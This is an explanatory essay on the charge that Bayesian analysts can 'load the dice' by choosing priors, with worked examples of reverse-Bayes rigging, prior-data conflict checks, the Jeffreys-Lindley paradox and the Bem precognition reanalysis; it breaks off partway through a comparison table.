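# The "loading the dice" objection to Bayesian inference

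## What the objection says, and the terms it needs

In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a probability for a hypothesis (the prior), gathers data, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability (the posterior). The posterior depends on the prior as well as on the data. Critics who raise the "loading the dice" objection argue that an analyst who is free to choose the prior can therefore choose the conclusion, and that the calculation only makes this choice look like a finding.

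Nobody disputes that the posterior depends on the prior. In July 1959 the American statistician Leonard J. Savage went to London to win British colleagues over to Bayesian methods. In the printed record of the meeting, *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), he granted that people who cannot agree on a prior cannot strictly agree on a posterior, but added that good data can bring their posteriors close together. The question is therefore how much the choice of prior changes the conclusion, and two calculations are enough to start answering it.

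### Bayes' rule in odds form

Write H for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | D) is the posterior, and P(D | H), the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, is the likelihood. The remaining term, P(D), is awkward, because it depends on every hypothesis under consideration. With two rival hypotheses it drops out when one divides the rule for H1 by the rule for H2:

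P(H1 | D) / P(H2 | D) = [P(D | H1) / P(D | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

Savage illustrated a related point with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black (H1) or three black and one red (H2). Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. A red ball is three times as probable under H1 as under H2, and a black ball a third as probable, so r red and b black draws give a Bayes factor of 3 to the power r − b. Five red and two black draws give 3³, or 27.

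A person who thought the two hypotheses equally probable now has odds of 27 to 1 for H1, a probability of 0.96. A person who gave H1 one chance in a hundred started with odds of 1 to 99 and now has odds of 27 to 99, a probability of 0.21. Both multiplied their odds by 27, but they still disagree about which urn is on the table.

Anyone who accepts the description of the urn has to accept the likelihood ratio of 27, but the description doesn't determine the prior odds. C. A. B. Smith therefore concluded at the London meeting that an investigator could report the likelihood ratio alone and let each reader multiply it by whatever prior odds seemed reasonable. Dienes (2016) similarly treats the Bayes factor as the amount by which anyone should shift belief between two theories.

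This answers the objection when the hypotheses are as definite as the two urns, but many hypotheses are not. "The coin is biased" doesn't specify how biased, so the data have no definite probability under it until the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible biases. Smith spread the probability evenly from 0 to 1 and expected that other choices would usually make little difference. But that distribution is itself a prior, and it is part of the Bayes factor, so a reader who supplies only prior odds cannot change it.

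### A prior for a proportion

Often the question is about a quantity, such as the proportion p of patients who recover on a new treatment. The prior is then a curve over all the values p might take. Statisticians commonly draw it from the Beta family, in which the curve Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

where a and b are positive numbers and the mean is a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat. Large values of a and b give a narrow peak around the mean.

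Suppose k of n patients recover. If each patient recovers independently with probability p, the likelihood is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying this by the Beta(a, b) prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Updating therefore adds the number of recoveries to a and the number of failures to b.

The posterior mean, (a + k) / (a + b + n), is a weighted average of the prior mean, with weight a + b, and the observed proportion k / n, with weight n. The prior therefore acts like a + b earlier observations, so a + b is its effective sample size. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) treats these observations as imaginary trials and traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that every prior should be interpretable as the posterior from some hypothetical past experiment.

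Take a trial in which 12 of 20 patients recover, an observed proportion of 0.60. Four analysts with different priors would report the following.

| Prior | Prior mean | Effective sample size | Posterior | Posterior mean | Posterior probability that p is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 2 | Beta(13, 9) | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Beta(2, 6) | 0.25 | 8 | Beta(14, 14) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
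| Beta(10, 30) | 0.25 | 40 | Beta(22, 38) | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Beta(30, 10) | 0.75 | 40 | Beta(42, 18) | 0.70 | above 0.99 |

With the same twenty patients, one analyst is nearly sure that the treatment works more often than not, and another is nearly sure that it does not. Each analyst's prior is equivalent to adding forty imaginary patients, twice the number of real ones. Beta(10, 30) would be a sensible prior if an earlier study had followed forty similar patients and seen about ten recover. Without such a study, the analyst has invented the data. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so an informed prior differs from a loaded one (a prior chosen because of the conclusion it produces) only in where the numbers came from.

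### Three versions of the charge

People who accuse Bayesians of loading the dice may mean deliberate rigging, unconscious adjustments by an honest analyst, or an arbitrariness that would remain even if nobody were biased. These accusations are worth separating because a defence against one may not answer another.

The simplest version of the objection is that an analyst can rig the prior. The analyst chooses a conclusion, works out which prior would produce it, and presents the result as though they had chosen the prior first. *Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors* (2026) calls this "prior hacking" and studies the mathematical conditions under which such a prior exists. Savage conceded that personal probabilities suffer from "vagueness and temptation to dishonesty", as do the prices that people name for their own possessions. The obvious remedy is to disclose the prior,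 since a reader who sees Beta(10, 30) can ask where the forty patients' worth of information came from.

An honest analyst can do the same without noticing. Savage explained this by comparison with prices. Once somebody has made a very good offer for a car, the owner finds it hard to say truthfully what the lowest acceptable price would have been. Likewise, a person who already knows the facts struggles to say what odds they would have offered beforehand, and an analyst who sets the prior after looking at the data has the same difficulty.

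Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much such choices can change results in conventional statistics. They reported that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard a different song. The result reached conventional significance (p = 0.040) only because the analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without the adjustment, the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect, was 0.33. They blame researchers' self-serving reading of ambiguous choices more than any wish to deceive. They reject Bayesian statistics as a cure because it adds another judgement, the prior, which researchers must make case by case. Their demonstration used no priors, so it supports this last point only by analogy, though the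 analogy is reasonable.

Unconscious adjustment is hard to police because Bayesians have respectable reasons for revising a prior. Good recommended a "device of imaginary results", in which you imagine a possible outcome, ask what you would believe if it happened, and work back to the prior you must already hold. His example was a person who correctly guesses forty cards in a row, each with five equally likely forms. The probability of doing this by luck alone is 5 to the power −40. Anyone who would then believe in extrasensory perception must have given it a prior probability above that figure.

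Doing this before the experiment is a way to find out what one thinks. Mayo (2015), in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, discusses changing the prior afterwards. She quotes Dennis Lindley, a leading subjective Bayesian, as saying in 1971 that he would modify a prior that "leads to an unacceptable posterior", and Good as allowing, in the same year, that actual results may sometimes justify a change. A surprising posterior can reveal that the prior misstated the analyst's opinion, but it can also simply be unwelcome, and the analyst may be no better able than an outsider to tell which. Committing to a prior before the data arrive helps with this problem, while publishing the final prior does not help much.

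Neither remedy addresses the charge of arbitrariness. Bayesians require a person's probabilities to be coherent, which means at least that they obey the laws of probability. The usual argument for coherence is based on betting. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30 should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets together cost $105 and pay back $100 whether the claim is true or false.

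Coherence rules out that kind of mistake and leaves a great deal open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a field trip on which observers see one hundred ravens, all black, and ask whether the next one will be black too. Three people might each have begun with a probability of one half that any given raven is black:

- A person with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior on the proportion of black ravens now gives the next raven a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99.
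- A person who regards each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin still says one half.
- A person who was certain that exactly 100 of the 200 local ravens were black, in an unknown order, now says zero.

All three are coherent and have updated correctly. Philosophers use the term "problem of the priors" for the search for further standards by which to choose between them. Declaring their honesty, publishing their priors, or sealing their priors in an envelope until after the field trip would not change the disagreement.

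### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Bayesians disagree about this problem. For a subjective Bayesian, a prior is a person's degree of belief, and any coherent prior is permissible. Savage defined this degree of belief through behaviour, as the probability corresponding to the odds that the person would barely be willing to offer on an event. A subjective Bayesian can still let evidence inform the prior. Sprenger, for example, holds that evidence does so but usually does not single out one rational value.

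Objective Bayesians want evidence or a rule to fix the prior. Given a symmetrical six-sided die and no other information, a subjective Bayesian says that one *may* give each face a probability of one sixth, and an objective Bayesian says that one *ought* to. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was the best-known objectivist at the time of the London meeting. Lindley also leaned that way then. He wrote in 1958, in a passage that M. S. Bartlett read into the record, that scientists' probabilities differ only because they have different information.

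To meet the objection, subjectivists have to explain why science can tolerate answers that depend on the analyst, since they already accept that answers do. Objectivists deny that the analyst is free to choose the prior, so they have to produce a rule for setting it and show that the rule gives one answer.

Critics in London were mostly criticizing the subjective school. David Cox complained that its answers vary between people, and over time for the same person, whereas conventional methods give a narrower but nearly impersonal answer that is easier to convey to others. Egon Pearson had the more practical difficulty that, in many situations, he could not imagine settling on prior numbers that would satisfy even himself. Bartlett also quoted the Dutch statistician David van Dantzig, who likened building statistics on personal valuations to "trying to gauge a fever thermometer by means of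 the patient's shivers".

Half a century later Gelman, a Bayesian, made the case in the voice of an imagined opponent in *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (2008), which grew out of an April Fool's blog post. He came to think the arguments were strong and should be accepted in some settings and refuted in others, and he deliberately left out his own replies. His opponent asks, "why should I believe your subjective prior?", and adds that anyone who did believe it could save effort by giving the Bayesian the data and asking for the posterior. The opponent also finds it suspicious that the right prior always turns out to be a normal, a gamma or a beta. That complaint has some force against the Beta family, which owes much of its popularity to its easy updating rule.

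The same opponent borrows a dilemma from the applied statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, who asked in 1986 why anyone should bother with a weak prior, or collect new data with a strong one, and accused Bayesians of avoiding the cases in between. Effective sample size measures how weak or strong a prior is. In the trial of twenty patients, a flat prior barely shifts the estimate, from 0.60 to 0.59. A prior worth 2,000 patients would leave the twenty real ones about one per cent of the weight, and few readers would overlook such a prior. Beta(2, 6) is one of the cases in between. It adds only eight imaginary patients, which is far less conspicuous than adding forty but enough to turn an apparent majority of recoveries into an even split.

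## Working backwards from a wanted conclusion to a prior

An analyst who wants a particular conclusion does not have to find a suitable prior by trial and error. Any two of the prior, the likelihood and the posterior determine the third, so the analyst can fix the posterior, take the likelihood from the data and solve for the prior. With two hypotheses this takes one division:

required prior odds = wanted posterior odds / Bayes factor

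In Savage's urn example, five red and two black draws multiplied the odds on the mostly red urn by a Bayes factor of 27. Someone who wants to end up undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, needs prior odds of 1 to 27 on that urn, or a probability of about 0.036. Someone who wants to end up 90 per cent sure of the mostly black urn needs prior odds of 1 to 243. The required prior becomes more extreme as draws accumulate. Fifteen red and five black draws give a Bayes factor of 3 to the power 10, so staying undecided would require prior odds of 1 to 59,049.

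Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this reversed calculation to Good's work of 1950. They recommend it for checking whether the prior that a claim needs is believable. They also report that some statisticians refuse to use it because it allows cheating. As Good stressed, Bayes' rule requires the prior and the posterior to be consistent with each other, regardless of which was written down first.

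For a quantity such as a recovery rate p, the same division applies at every value of p:

prior(p) ∝ wanted posterior(p) / likelihood(p)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The division works wherever the likelihood is above zero. Where it is zero, the data have ruled the value out, and no prior can give it a posterior above zero. (A value with a prior of exactly zero also keeps a posterior of zero, whatever the data.) This is the only restriction for a finite list of hypotheses. For a continuous quantity, the resulting curve must also have a finite area under it, or it can't be scaled into a probability distribution.

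This last condition limits which posteriors the analyst can choose. Held and colleagues work out the limit for normal distributions, using precision, which is one divided by the variance. The required prior precision is the wanted posterior precision minus the precision of the data. An analyst with a normal prior can therefore centre the posterior anywhere, but the posterior must be more precise than the data alone would make it.

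### Fourteen recoveries out of twenty

Suppose 14 of 20 patients recover on a new treatment, but an analyst would prefer to report a recovery rate of one half. A flat prior gives the posterior Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 0.68.

A beta distribution has a mean of one half when its two numbers are equal. The data add 14 to the first number and 6 to the second, so the prior's second number must exceed its first by 8. The simplest choice is Beta(1, 9), which leads to the posterior Beta(15, 15). Dividing the wanted posterior by the likelihood gives the same prior. The posterior is proportional to p^14 × (1 − p)^14 and the likelihood to p^14 × (1 − p)^6, so the quotient is proportional to (1 − p)^8, the shape of Beta(1, 9).

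The analyst's prior is equivalent to adding ten imaginary patients, of whom one recovered. That is half as many as in the real trial, and it was enough to eliminate the apparent majority.

The analyst can't get every posterior with a mean of one half. For the much wider Beta(5, 5), the quotient would be p^−10 × (1 − p)^−2, which rises so fast near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. Reaching that posterior would mean removing real patients from the trial, and a beta prior can only add imaginary ones.

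The number of imaginary patients also has to grow with the trial. If 140 of 200 patients recover, the observed proportion is still 0.70, but the prior's second number must now exceed its first by 80. Beta(1, 81) meets this condition. It represents 82 imaginary patients, one of whom recovered, and has a mean of about 0.012. With 1,400 recoveries among 2,000 patients, the analyst would need Beta(1, 801). An analyst can still reach the wanted conclusion as the trial grows, but only by claiming to hold a stronger and more unusual prior opinion.

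### When the evidence itself is uncertain

These calculations assume that the analyst knows exactly what happened in the trial. Clive Cenxin Aw and Peter Sidajaya drop that assumption in *Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors*. Their setting has a list of possible states, a list of possible readings, and a table with the probability of each reading in each state. The evidence is a probability distribution over the readings. To update on it, a person computes the posterior for each reading and then averages these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its reading under that distribution.

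For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are ill, and doesn't want to change their mind. They take a home test that comes out positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The strip is faint, and they are only 70 per cent sure that it shows a positive. A genuine update would raise the probability of illness from 10 to 24 per cent. If they instead claim to have started at about 3.5 per cent, the same update brings them to 10 per cent, and they appear to have learned from the test while keeping their original opinion. Aw and Sidajaya compare this to a patient who belatedly mentions hidden evidence of never having been sick.

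They know of no formula that gives the hacked prior directly, but a short iteration finds it whenever it exists:

1. Start with any prior that gives every state some probability, and calculate how probable it makes each reading.
2. Divide the probability that the evidence gives each reading by the figure from step 1.
3. For each state, average these ratios, weighting each by the probability of that reading in that state.
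4. Divide the target probability of each state by its average. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the next prior.

For the home test, a starting value of 0.5 leads to 0.067, then 0.037, then 0.035, where it settles.

They prove that this works for every target and every body of evidence if and only if every state has some chance of producing every reading, meaning that no entry in the table is zero.

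Hacking is impossible when a process produces a different reading for each state, without error, because the reading then determines the posterior whatever the prior was. If the readings instead have the same probabilities in every state, they carry no information, and the person can declare the target as the prior. Aw and Sidajaya also discuss absorbing processes, in which some states are permanent once entered. These have zeros in the table and permit some targets but not others. The home test would be similarly restricted if healthy people never tested positive, because a person 70 per cent sure of a positive would then have to give illness a probability of at least 0.7.

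Real measurements usually have some error in every direction, so the exceptions offer little protection. But the theorem shows only that a suitable prior exists, not that analysts choose one to get the conclusion they want. Aw and Sidajaya leave open how easy hacking is in a given case, although their simulations suggest that noisier processes are easier to hack.

### The trace a rigged prior can leave

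Once the analyst publishes the prior, a reader can calculate how probable it made the data that actually arrived. This is the prior predictive probability. For k recoveries among n patients and a Beta(a, b) prior, it is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n, and B(x, y) is the area under the curve p^(x−1) × (1 − p)^(y−1).

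A flat prior makes all 21 possible results of a twenty-patient trial equally probable, so it gives 14 recoveries a probability of 1 in 21. Beta(1, 9) gives its highest probability, 0.31, to no recoveries, and only about 1 in 3,300 to 14 recoveries. The observed result was therefore about 160 times more probable under the flat prior. The gap is far larger for the 200-patient trial, where 140 recoveries had a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10^31 under Beta(1, 81) and 1 in 201 under a flat prior.

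Every exact result is improbable in a large trial, so a low probability for the observed result isn't alarming in itself. Box (1980) therefore proposed a tail probability in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. The analyst adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all possible results that are no more probable than the observed one. A very small total means that the data would have surprised anyone who really held the prior. For Beta(1, 9), these results are 14 to 20 recoveries, and the total is 0.0005.

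Box applied the check to the prior and the rest of the model together, so a small total could also mean, for instance, that the patients did not recover independently of one another. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) checked the two separately. By their definition, a prior conflicts with the data when it puts most of its weight on parameter values that make the observed data surprising, although other values in the model would fit. They test for this using only the part of the data that bears on the parameter, which here is the number of recoveries. The order in which patients recovered can show a fault in the model, but not in the prior. In one of their examples, with a Beta(5, 20) prior, the tail probability was 0.0001 for nine successes in ten trials and 0.74 for one success in ten.

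The check can catch the kind of rigging that critics describe. *Bayesian Model Checking* (Theimer, 2022), a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, starts from the objection that an analyst can pick a prior that makes accepting a system inevitable. In its example, a system must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. With a Beta(99, 1) prior, the analysis still supports acceptance after the system succeeds in only 85 per cent of 80 trials. But Box's tail probability for that prior falls below 0.05 even with only 20 trials at the same success rate.

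A small tail probability shows that the prior and the data disagree, but not that the analyst cheated. Someone who took Beta(1, 9) from a real earlier study would get the same 0.0005. Held and colleagues applied the check to seven randomised trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19, using the pooled result of the other six trials as the prior for each. The lowest tail probability was 0.05, for a trial of 29 patients, and the large RECOVERY trial had 0.22. Priors with a documented source can also fail the check, but these mostly agreed with the new data.

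It is less clear what the analyst should do after a failure. Evans and Moshonov think that adjusting the prior just to remove the conflict is hard to justify, and they prefer to collect more data where possible. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) suggests building an ordered series of progressively weaker priors without using the observed data. The analyst then moves along the series until the conflict disappears, so the data determine how far the analyst goes but not which priors are in the series.

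The tail probability can also depend on how the trial was designed. With a flat prior and a fixed number of patients, it is always 1. But if the doctors had planned to continue until the first recovery, and that came with the fortieth patient, Evans and Moshonov's formula gives 1/40 for the same flat prior and the same likelihood. They explain that a flat prior is less neutral in this design because it gives weight to recovery rates so close to zero that the trial might hardly ever end. For continuous quantities, *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) points out that the tail probability can also change with the choice of summary statistic, even between summaries that carry the same information. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this problem with an alternative check based on how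 far the posterior moves from the prior.

### Rigged priors that pass the check

Beta(1, 9) was a clumsy choice, because some other priors that produce the same result are much harder to catch. With 14 recoveries out of 20, any beta prior whose second parameter exceeds its first by 8 gives a posterior mean of exactly one half.

| Prior | Imaginary patients | Prior mean | Probability given to 14 of 20 | Tail probability |
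|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 0.10 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.0005 |
| Beta(10, 18) | 28 | 0.36 | 1 in 120 | 0.015 |
| Beta(100, 108) | 208 | 0.48 | 1 in 33 | 0.085 |

The last prior passes the check at the usual threshold of 0.05. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) explains that when a prior is worth far more observations than the trial contains, the check becomes roughly an ordinary significance test of whether the recovery rate equals the prior mean. Twenty patients are too few to reject a rate of one half when 14 recover. However, the analyst has to claim the equivalent of 208 earlier patients, which a reader who calculates the effective sample size will notice. With the same recovery rate in a larger trial, the check would reject such a prior. Even a prior with all its weight on one half gives 140 recoveries out of 200 a tail probability of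 about 1 in 70 million.

A check for conflict between the prior and the data cannot detect a prior rigged in the direction the data already point, however much data there is. Suppose the analyst who saw 14 recoveries out of 20 wants that result to look conclusive. Multiplying both counts by ten gives the prior Beta(140, 60), with a mean of 0.70. The observed count is now the most probable result under the prior, so the tail probability is 1, the highest possible value. The posterior is Beta(154, 66), which in effect counts the same trial eleven times. Its standard deviation is 0.031, against 0.097 with a flat prior, and the probability that more than 60 per cent of patients recover rises from 0.80 to above 0.99.

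The check misses this because it compares the location of the data with that of the prior, and here they coincide. Evans and Jang (2011) proved that, as data accumulate, the tail probability converges to a measure of how surprising the true value is under the prior. If the true recovery rate is close to 0.70, Beta(140, 60) will keep passing the check no matter how many patients join the trial. Only the effective sample size shows that the prior carries as much weight as 200 imaginary patients.

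The check also reveals little when the prior consists of odds between two definite hypotheses. In the urn example, a person who gives the mostly red urn a prior probability of 0.1 reaches a posterior probability of 0.75 after five red and two black draws, compared with 0.96 from equal prior odds. The tail probability is 0.087, which most analysts would accept. A person who starts at 0.99 ends above 0.999, with a tail probability of 1. The check can produce a warning when a hypothesis has a very low prior probability and the data favour it, but the reader could already see that the prior probability was very low.

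## Testing a hypothesis: how the assumed effect size decides the verdict

Researchers often ask whether a treatment has any effect, comparing the null hypothesis that it has none with the hypothesis that it has some. Like "the coin is biased", "some effect" gives the data no definite probability until the analyst adds a prior, in this case for the size of the effect if there is one. That prior becomes part of the Bayes factor, so readers can't replace it with their own the way they can with the prior odds.

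### The marginal likelihood

To find the probability of the data under "some effect", the analyst calculates the likelihood at every possible effect size and averages the results, weighting each by its prior. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood:

P(D | H1) = ∫ P(D | θ) × g(θ) dθ

Here θ is the effect size and g(θ) is the height of the prior curve at θ. The null hypothesis allows only one effect size, zero, so it needs no averaging.

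Suppose 100 patients take a drug and their blood pressure falls by 2.5 mmHg on average. Individual changes have a known standard deviation of 10 mmHg, so the average has a standard error of 1 mmHg. The result is 2.5 standard errors from zero (z = 2.5), with a two-sided p-value of 0.012.

If the prior on the effect is a normal curve centred on zero, the Bayes factor has an exact formula. Under the null hypothesis, the sample average varies around zero with a variance of (data variance) / n. Under "some effect", it also varies around zero, but the prior variance is added to that figure. Dividing the height of the null hypothesis's curve at the observed average by the height of the other curve gives

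BF in favour of the null = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r / (1 + r))

where r = n × (prior variance) / (data variance). The same 100 patients give these results:

| Prior standard deviation (mmHg) | r | Bayes factor for no effect | Posterior probability of no effect, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 5.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 22.6 | 511 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.81 |

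The data mildly favour an effect when the prior standard deviation is 10 mmHg, but favour the hypothesis of no effect when it is 100 mmHg. This happens because the test averages the likelihood over the prior, and the likelihood is high only for effects near 2.5 mmHg. The narrower prior puts 19 per cent of its probability on falls between 0 and 5 mmHg, while the wider one puts only 2 per cent there. Most of the wider prior's remaining probability is on effects that the data have nearly ruled out, such as a fall of 80 mmHg, and these pull the average down.

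Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proved that such a reversal is possible whenever the absolute value of z is above 1. The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis starts at 1 when r is zero, falls to a minimum at r = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. It passes 1 again at what Lovric calls the flip point, where r is about 511 for z = 2.5.

This gives an unfair advantage to anyone who wants to find no effect, because they can make the factor in favour of no effect as large as they like by widening the prior. Someone who wants to find an effect can get at most 5.5 to 1 in its favour with a normal prior centred on zero. Even a prior with all its weight on 2.5 mmHg, the most favourable choice, would give only 23 to 1.

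A prior can determine the result of a test without showing any of the warning signs of a rigged estimate. A prior with a standard deviation of 100 mmHg has an effective sample size of one hundredth of a patient. Box's tail probability for the observed average is 0.98, so there is no sign of conflict with the data. Assuming there is an effect, its posterior mean is 2.48 mmHg with a prior standard deviation of 10 mmHg and 2.50 mmHg with one of 100 mmHg, so the prior has almost no influence on the estimate either.

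### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The number r also grows with the number of patients. Suppose the analyst keeps the prior standard deviation at 10 mmHg and larger trials also end at z = 2.5.

| Patients | Average fall (mmHg) | p-value | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 44 |

A conventional test rejects the null hypothesis equally firmly each time, while the Bayes factor shifts steadily towards the null. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. In 1957 Lindley described a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level although the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95 per cent. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had been publishing the same finding since 1935. It grew out of a practical problem, fitting curves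 to the travel times of earthquake waves, which Jeffreys described to the statistician Ronald Fisher in a 1934 letter. The usual practice was to keep an extra term if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and Jeffreys wanted a rule he could justify.

Jeffreys thought that the dependence on sample size was correct, and the million-patient trial shows why. If the drug's effect were close to the size the prior allows for, a million patients would almost certainly have shown an average fall far larger than 0.025 mmHg. The observed fall is unlikely if the drug has no effect, but it is even less likely under the alternative hypothesis, which predicts larger effects.

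According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), the paradox arises for almost any prior that the analyst holds fixed as the sample grows, so it is not a trick with priors. However, the width of the prior determines how soon the paradox appears, so an analyst could still load the dice by choosing the width. Lovric considers a trial of 5,000 people with z = 1.96. A prior standard deviation of 0.05, measured in standard deviations of the data, gives a Bayes factor of 0.62 in favor of no effect, while a prior standard deviation of 2 gives 20.7.

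In another of Lovric's examples, with 50 observations and z = 2, the Bayes factor is 0.83 when the prior standard deviation is 0.8 and 1.47 when it is 1.5. Lovric counts these as opposite conclusions, but both factors are close to 1, so two analysts who obtained them should both say that the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses.

In the same year as Lindley's article, Bartlett pointed out that widening the prior on the effect while the data stay fixed shifts the test toward the null hypothesis. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the Bayes factor for the null grows without limit whatever the data are, so an infinitely wide prior makes the test meaningless. A very wide prior chosen to express ignorance about the size of the effect therefore counts heavily against there being an effect.

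*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that evidence for an effect of exactly zero, such as a Bayes factor favouring the null hypothesis, does not establish that the effect is too small to matter. An analyst who wants to know whether the effect matters in practice can compare effects below some agreed size with effects above it.

### Why more data do not make the Bayes factors agree

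When the aim is to estimate an effect, the influence of the prior usually fades as data accumulate. In a test, part of it stays. For a large sample and a single unknown effect, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is approximately

log(likelihood at the best estimate) − ½ log n + log(prior density at the best estimate) + a constant

*Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) gives a general version of this expansion. The prior appears only in the third term, which does not grow with the sample size. Two analysts with different priors on effect size share all the other terms, so the ratio of their Bayes factors is close to the ratio of their prior densities at the best estimate. As the sample grows, it approaches the ratio of those densities at the true value.

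In the blood-pressure example, the prior with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg is 9.7 times as high at 2.5 mmHg as the prior with a standard deviation of 100 mmHg. The two Bayes factors in the table, 0.46 and 4.4, differ by about the same ratio. If 900 patients show the same average fall, z rises to 7.5 and the Bayes factors become 53 billion to 1 and 5.5 billion to 1, both in favor of an effect. They are still 9.7 times apart, but the choice between the two priors no longer changes the verdict.

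Evidence for a true null hypothesis builds up much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size. If 10,000 patients show an average change of exactly zero, the narrower prior gives 100 to 1 for no effect and the wider one gives 1,000 to 1. More data will eventually lead both analysts to the true hypothesis, but their disagreement can matter for a long time when the evidence is moderate.

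The Bayesian information criterion, a widely used approximation, drops the prior term, but an analyst who uses it still in effect accepts a particular prior, without having to defend it. For the 100 patients the criterion gives √100 × exp(−2.5²/2), or 0.44 for no effect, whoever does the calculation. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that the error in this approximation generally does not vanish as the sample grows. The exception is a prior that carries as much information as a single imaginary observation. In the trial, that prior has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, which is why 0.44 is so close to 0.46.

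Supporters of Bayes factors have a more direct reply. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) treats the prior on effect size as part of the hypothesis, so someone who changes it is asking a different question and should get a different answer. This is a good reply when a theory predicts effects of a certain size, since a theory that predicts large effects should lose support when the effect turns out to be small. It is weaker when the prior is a software default and the published conclusion is only that an effect does or doesn't exist. Bartoš and colleagues still want analysts to check that modest changes to the prior do not reverse the conclusion.

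### The precognition dispute

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants as evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events. Bem reversed the order of events in well-known psychological experiments. In one pair of experiments, for example, participants practised material after taking a memory test on it. In Experiment 1, 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the side at random. When the picture was erotic, they chose the correct curtain 53.1 per cent of the time. This was about 2.5 standard errors above chance, almost exactly as strong as the blood-pressure result.

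Eight of the nine experiments reached conventional significance by one-sided tests. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, and the combined z was 6.66.

In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues partly blamed the experiments. Bem had tested several kinds of picture and looked for differences between men and women, which made a striking result more likely to arise by chance. They also reanalysed the data with Bayes factors. For the effect size they used a standard Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails that puts half its probability on effects larger than 1 in either direction. It was the default for this test, and they did not feel qualified to make more specific assumptions in such a contentious area.

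They calculated Bayes factors for ten tests, because one experiment contained two. On a scale adapted from Jeffreys, in which a factor above 3 is "substantial", one test gave substantial evidence for precognition and three gave substantial evidence against it. The other six gave little evidence either way.

The same article contains a much lower prior, a probability of 10^−20 that precognition exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues used it only to illustrate why a sceptic needs extraordinary evidence. With that prior, even an experiment that favoured precognition by 19 to 1 would raise its probability only to 1.9 × 10^−19. One reason they gave for starting low was that casinos make a profit. A roulette player who started with €100, bet €10 each time and guessed colours with 53.1 per cent accuracy would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching €1 million.

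But this prior did not affect their Bayes factors, and any reader could replace it. They also calculated that about 2,000 participants performing as well as those in Experiment 1 would be enough to overcome it. The choice of the Cauchy curve attracted less notice at first but had more effect on the published numbers.

In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, a reply published later that year, Bem, Utts and Johnson called the Cauchy prior "wildly unrealistic". That prior gave a probability of 0.57 to effects of at least 0.8, which psychologists consider large, and 0.06 to effects above 10. They argued that if precognition were that strong, there would be no debate about it. They proposed a "knowledge-based" prior instead, a normal curve centred on zero with 90 per cent of its probability on effects smaller than 0.5. They based it on typical effect sizes in psychology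 and in earlier research on psychic phenomena.

Their comparison follows. From here on, a factor above 1 favours precognition.

| Experiment | Two-sided p-value | Factor with the knowledge-based prior | Factor with the standard Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 4.94 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 3.45 | 1.05 |
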